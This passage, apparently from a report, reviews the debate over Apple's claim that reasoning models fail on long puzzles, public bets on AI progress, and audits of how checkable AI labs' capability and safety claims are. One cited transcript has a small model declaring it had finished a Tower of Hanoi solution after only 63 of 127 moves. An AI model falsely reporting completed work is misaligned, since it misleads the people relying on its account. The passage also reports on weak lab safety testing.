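The revised paper leaves these puzzles out. In its reply to critics, the team writes that a four-seat boat "fundamentally changes the problem structure," but doesn't plainly admit that the original puzzles had no solution. The team's better defense is that most of the models it tested already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves, so the impossible puzzles mostly added more zeros to scores that had already reached zero.

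### A rebuttal with errors of its own

Lawsen's comment appeared within days, and Claude Opus did most of the writing. The comment was right about the boat. Its argument about the Tower of Hanoi was wrong in the first version because it assumed that a model rewrites its full list of moves after every move, which the models didn't do. Under that assumption, an answer for n disks would take about 5 × (2^n)² tokens and reach the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models Apple tested began to fail. According to a footnote, a human reviewer had suggested the assumption, and Claude's own draft had used the correct one.

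The corrected calculation puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, well past the point where the models' accuracy collapsed. Lawsen acknowledged this and offered a new explanation, that the models had deliberately stopped early. His evidence was an output posted on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long." This may explain some failures, but not those in which a model made an illegal move a fifth of the way through.

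Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks and reported "very high accuracy," without giving figures. In a footnote, Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result suggests that the models knew the method, but the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so they may have remembered the program. Writing the program is also a different skill from carrying out thousands of steps without error.

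Both sides corrected their papers in public, and each kept its main conclusion after losing some of the evidence for it.

### What later tests confirmed

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and published their code. They had to estimate Apple's success rates from charts because Apple's paper didn't give the numbers.

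For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. This avoided the problem of long answers, but Gemini still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. It also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard, as Apple had reported. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

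*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then tried to put disk 5 on disk 3. After 63 of the 127 necessary moves, its output said that it had finished.

The River Crossing results were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, ten times each. Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. That puzzle is fairly easy despite its size, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never separates anyone from their agent. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-seat boat, a puzzle with very few solutions.

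It also had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Apple had used for its three-pair puzzle. Apple's defense of its River Crossing result therefore holds for the models Apple tested but not for another model from the same year.

Nobody appears to have published results for the leading 2026 models on Apple's own puzzles. The closest evidence comes from *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), which used a different task that also becomes harder with depth, as more steps build on one another. These are the numbers of correct answers without tools:

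| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The scores at the greatest depth are close to the 1 in 220 that a trivial strategy would get. When the researchers let a model write and run code, it answered 44 of 50 correctly.

Apple's narrow finding has held up well. Language models make mistakes when they must carry out a long series of dependent steps without tools, and a longer token limit doesn't fix this. But Apple's broader claim of "fundamental barriers" has not held up well. Eleven months after the paper appeared, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, despite the trouble models have listing 255 moves correctly.

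### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Apple's researchers had to defend their conclusion after the fact. Some skeptics commit themselves beforehand. On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks:

| Level | Tasks |
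|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert published proofs into a form a computer can check |

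If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel that both men accept will decide. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. Ten separate systems, each built for one task, would not count.

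At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he is at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000), while Marcus needs only a 9% chance. The published terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also include a pledge by both men to donate their full amounts whoever wins. The loser therefore gives up only the choice of charity, which weakens any inference about Brundage's beliefs.

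Brundage loses the bet if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. Failing to write the books, write the screenplays and make the discoveries would be enough, even if it managed the other seven. In a January 2025 snapshot, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance. Metaculus also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030, so Marcus could win the bet even if AI made a great deal of progress.

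Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on September 2 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero." Marcus is one of the bettors, not a judge, and his count looks too low for at least two tasks. Later that month GPT-6 Astra nearly completed Chollet's ARC-AGI-3, although the judges might want more than grid games before they count the "almost any new video game" task as solved.

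The proof task has a more exact standard. Daniel Litt, who later checked the unit distance proof, raised concerns, and the bettors then clarified that AI must convert all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that this is achievable. But OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem departed from the written argument in places, and the judges will have to decide whether a valid proof of the same theorem counts as a conversion if its argument differs from the paper's.

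No such standard exists for a "Pulitzer-caliber" book. The panel's taste could settle the bet.

### Terms that need no judge

A bet can avoid this by using published numbers. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. (This is Marcus Abramovitch, not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt, who bet on a crash, would win if at least two of these things happened:

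- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Marcus has asked Remmelt to pay before the bet's deadline. The bet's numerical criteria made the outcome easy to judge, but they define a crash so strictly that share prices could fall a long way without meeting them. The bettors acknowledged that good criteria were hard to find.

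*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is more carefully worded. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 that US real GDP per person will not grow by 15% or more within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 that it will. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound after a deep recession won't count. At 4-to-1 odds, MacAskill's side would break even on average if explosive growth had a 20% chance. However, the bet measures economic growth, and AI could become extremely capable without making the economy grow that fast.

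### Brooks's yearly scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has staked only his reputation on his predictions. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, human space travel, and robotics and AI, and promised to review them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh annual update. The next, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), includes a section called "What I Nearly Got Wrong" and another on developments that surprised him and that he had missed in 2018.

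Brooks grades his own predictions, which is a weakness. But the original dates are public, so readers can dispute his grades, and he can't quietly move a deadline. Marcus accuses Elon Musk of quietly moving deadlines. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he predicted superhuman AI for all digital work by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million each time and got no reply.

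Brooks's newer predictions will be harder to grade than his predictions of dated events, which either happen or don't. In 2026 he retired his long tables from 2018, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few dated events remained and that many technologies had gone in directions nobody expected. He will continue the yearly reviews with five "directional" predictions that run to 2036. One of them, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, is that Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States and that "No one else matters." Readers in 2036 could easily disagree about whether a third company had mattered.

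### What makes a skeptic useful

Popper's standard applies to skeptics too. They should state a test that others can run and the result that would change their minds. Apple did the first part well, publishing its prompts and describing its puzzles in enough detail for the Spanish team to find the limits of its conclusion. But it named no score or date at which it would withdraw that conclusion, so a later model that solves ten disks would not refute anything in the paper.

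A claim that AI can't do something needs a deadline, because otherwise it may mean only "not yet," which nobody can refute. An outside judge matters most when the test involves taste, as Marcus's tally of his own bet shows. A judge is hardly necessary when the terms are clear enough, as Thomas Bloom's correction of OpenAI's Erdős claim showed.

Corrections are also a reason to trust a skeptic more. Lawsen's paper still includes its original faulty calculation in an appendix, so readers can see what changed. Skeptics who never report an error may not be checking for them. Skeptics also have incentives, since calling AI reasoning an illusion gets a paper more attention than reporting errors in long lists of moves.

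### The reply that a test is not the ability

When a model passes a test, skeptics often argue that the result doesn't show the general ability the test was meant to measure. Shojaee and colleagues use this argument to defend their ban on tools. They compare the ban to making students do integrals by hand on an exam. Software could produce the answers, but the teacher already knows them and wants to find out whether the students understand the method.

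The gap between Astra's FrontierMath score and its work for Epoch supports the argument. But if a correct list of moves doesn't prove that a model can reason, an incorrect list doesn't prove that it can't. Shojaee and colleagues admit that their puzzles cover "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks," which should have limited their conclusions from failure as much as it limits anyone's conclusions from success.

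The ban on tools also makes the claim narrower than many readers assumed. It concerns what a model can do unaided, while many people now use models that can write and run code. Marcus argues for a broader version in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026). He says that pure language models will not reach AGI without symbolic methods, meaning traditional explicit rules and programs, and that the labs have quietly begun adding them. The jump from 1% to 88% with code is consistent with his view, but equally consistent with the labs' view that a language model can learn to use whatever tools it needs. To distinguish between these views, Marcus would have to specify which systems count as "pure" before seeing how they perform.

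His bet with Brundage handles the problem better. Both men agreed in writing that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If the judges find that AI has done it, Marcus can't reply that the tasks were the wrong ones.

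## How many published claims outsiders can check

Dozens of people checked the Riemann proof within a day, and nine mathematicians rebuilt OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Labs publish many other claims in launch announcements, technical reports and model cards (short documents that describe a model and its limits), but few get that much attention. Several researchers have tried to count how many of these claims come with enough information for an outsider to check them.

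### Sixty-one claims from twelve developers

*From Claim to Check*, a 2026 audit by Chaudhury, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. It used a six-field rubric to score whether an outsider could validate each claim using only what the developer had released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer hadn't fully described the test, or outsiders lacked access to something they needed to repeat it.

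For example, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The six questions below differ from Chaudhury's fields but cover the same causes of failure.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the claim precise enough to be wrong? | Yes. It means 40 correct answers to 41 private problems. |
| Do readers know which model and settings OpenAI used? | Partly. OpenAI gave the best score from any level of reasoning effort. |
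| Do readers know how the test works? | Mostly. Epoch publishes its instructions and testing code. |
| Can outsiders use the model? | Yes. OpenAI sells access to it. |
| Can outsiders get the questions? | No. Only two of the tier's 43 problems are public. |
| Can outsiders rule out contamination? | Partly. The training data is secret, but Astra also did well on problems OpenAI didn't have. |

The claim is precise and probably true, but it fails because the test questions are hidden. Epoch has the questions and can repeat the test, so someone may still be able to verify a claim that is "not directly verifiable." *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that OpenAI also called Astra its "most aligned model." That phrase fails at the first question because a reader would need to know which tests and which earlier models OpenAI meant before looking for a counterexample.

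Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept, and its 21% figure is rough. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because claims from the same document tend to share its faults. The result also depends on which documents and claims Chaudhury selected. Chaudhury is the study's only author and designed the rubric, and another grader might be more or less strict about what counts as ambiguous.

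### Other counts, with similar results

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, drawn from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a standard set of tests for language models. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated, with the others in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Chaudhury's, because a claim can have good support even if an outsider couldn't repeat the test behind it.

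Labs also make claims about why their models work. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) studied a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Twenty-eight of them contained a total of 73 claims that some part of the model's design or training was new.

| Evidence that the new part helped | Claims |
|---|---|
| A comparison with and without it, at the same model size and with the same training data and number of tokens | 19 (26%) |
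| A comparison in which other things also changed | 20 (27%) |
| No comparison | 34 (47%) |

Only the 19 controlled comparisons can show what the new part contributed. ARC Prize showed why this matters when its ablations of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model found that the model's much-publicized design added little. Only one of the 40 reports disclosed the mixture of training data, the number of tokens and the computing power, all of which someone would need to repeat the training. Only four reported more than one training run, so readers usually can't tell how much of a result was luck.

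AI models did the grading in this study. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report, and Grok 4.7 settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the passages they quoted were in the reports, but it couldn't check whether the models had understood them. Grok's reading decided 33 of the 73 claims, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Türkoğlu notes that an untested claim may still be true.

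Many models have no published safety result for outsiders to check. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and could match a published safety result to only 31. For nine of those 31, the result was available by launch day. People had been able to download DeepSeek's R1 for eight months when its safety figures appeared in *Nature*. The companies may have run other tests privately. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figures don't show whether American ones do better.

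### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Counts of individual claims miss the subjects on which companies publish nothing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023, starts with a list of what companies ought to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. Of these, 34 cover how a company built its main model, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

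Seven of the companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the team and an AI agent searched public documents. Two people then scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They resolved their disagreements through discussion. The companies could also object or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
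|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

The fall in the average score in 2025 doesn't measure how much less companies are disclosing, because the researchers also changed the test. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the revised ones were stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. The 2024 average may also have been unusually high, because companies that year could add new information in reports they wrote for the Index.

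The evidence is firmer that some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was one of the highest scorers. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, partly because of the new items. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, they shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

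A few of the 100 items matter more to a skeptic than the total. One covers whether the company publishes the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its capability tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for this. Another covers the overlap between training data and test questions. No company disclosed this adequately, so outsiders lacked the information to judge contamination or, as Mossel argued, novelty.

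Companies that released their model weights weren't always open about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their models but averaged 30 points on the Index. The Index measures disclosure, not accuracy, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that 95% of its claims are true.

### Safety results that didn't explain the conclusion

A company may publish its results without explaining what they mean. In 2025, critics said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had done this in reports on testing their models for dangerous abilities.

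OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but couldn't yet do so. It reported four biology tests of o3. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered the test nearly exhausted. OpenAI didn't say what score would have changed its conclusion. That conclusion may have been right, because answering questions about biology is different from guiding a novice through laboratory work. But the scores alone suggested the opposite, and OpenAI needed to explain why it didn't give them more weight.

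Anthropic gave even less detail about some of the results it used to rule out dangerous hacking ability in Claude Opus 4. For tests on three simulated networks, it wrote only that the model had shown "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of the three. Publishing the code wouldn't have solved either problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting test results, also distinguishes between scores that others can reproduce and scores that readers can interpret.

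Tests for dangerous abilities also reverse a lab's usual incentive to get high scores, which help advertise a model. A low score on these tests helps show that the model is safe, and a lab can get one by testing the model badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better tools and instructions, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model wasn't dangerous, but its tests had not established this. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability. It later counted the best of several attempts, which is closer to how people use a model, and the score rose to about 0.72.

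Labs have improved some of their practices since then. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's April 2026 policy promised public risk reports with as few redactions as possible, and fuller private versions for outside reviewers. For one test, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that changes to the web wouldn't affect later testers' results. But Anthropic still redacted important parts of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests behind its safety claims. So far, the improvements have mostly benefited the few reviewers labs choose.

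### A proposed rule for safety papers

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the leading AI research conferences, to set a minimum standard for papers that claim an advanced model is safe. It would apply to claims that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that test results justify its release. The standard would cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. It would also cover smaller models if the paper reports testing them for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computers without human help or copying themselves.

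The rule wouldn't apply to a test score alone. A paper could report that a model scored 90% on a knowledge test without meeting the new standard, but it would have to meet the standard to claim that the score shows the model is safe to release. The rule therefore wouldn't cover most of the capability claims that labs advertise.

Authors would have to list every safety claim in the paper and the artifacts needed to check it. The proposal gives examples:

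| Claim | Artifacts needed |
|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rules and the exact model version |
| Training reduced toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the model used to give rewards, the testing code and the original model |
| Outside testers found no meaningful help with weapons | The test procedure, the threshold and the reason for it, and the range of questions |

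They would also have to say whether they tested the version that customers get, with its usual safeguards, and how uncertain the results are. Disclosing which version was tested would have prevented some of the confusion over o3, whose released version differed from the one that produced its famous scores.

Authors would publish these artifacts by default. If publication could help someone misuse a model, the authors could show the artifacts privately to a panel and publish a summary. If even a private review were too dangerous, the claim could stay in the paper as background, but the authors could not use it to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

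The panel would have five to seven members on three-year terms. They would read the material in a secure environment that records who opened each file, and they could not keep copies. Members would have to withdraw from a case if they had written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years or had recently received money from the lab. For each paper, the panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the hidden evidence supports the claim. Unlike an embedded assessor, the panel would see only the evidence for the paper under review.

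In an invented example from the proposal, a lab claims that its model stays below a weapons-related threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel accepts the claim but reports that the AI judge disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample, and that nobody tested the model as an agent with tools. These details would help readers judge how far to trust the result without seeing the prompts.

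### Objections and replies

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the panel would need 200 to 300 hours to review five papers, the most it would accept in a trial year, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member for each paper. That workload is manageable, but the estimate assumes that government institutes or other partners will provide the secure computers. From the third year, if more papers needed private review than the panel could handle, a single member with the right expertise would review some and partner institutions would review others. The full panel would keep the claims likely to have the most influence on policy. The proposal would start with a less demanding year in which authors only fill in the checklist.

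Some critics worry about misuse, because prompts that reveal a dangerous ability may be dangerous too. Private review would address much of this concern. Ethics boards already read confidential medical records, and security teams study software flaws before the public hears about them. A leak is still possible, and few people are both qualified to review this material and independent of the labs. The proposal is inconsistent about who could serve on the panel. Its main text limits membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, but an appendix also allows evaluators such as METR, which rely on labs for access. NeurIPS would have to decide whether such evaluators are independent enough.

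The hardest objection to answer is that labs would publish less. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs value the prestige of a peer-reviewed paper. They add that readers judging a claim should know if the lab can't show its evidence even in private. Both points are reasonable, but they apply only to labs that submit their safety claims to a conference. OpenAI announced Astra's abilities and Anthropic announced Mythos's on their own websites, where NeurIPS has no authority.

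Companies can also withdraw from voluntary disclosure. Fourteen submitted reports to the Transparency Index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. Unless regulators or customers ask for the same evidence, the rule could apply mostly to university researchers, who have fewer models to release and less reason to withhold information.
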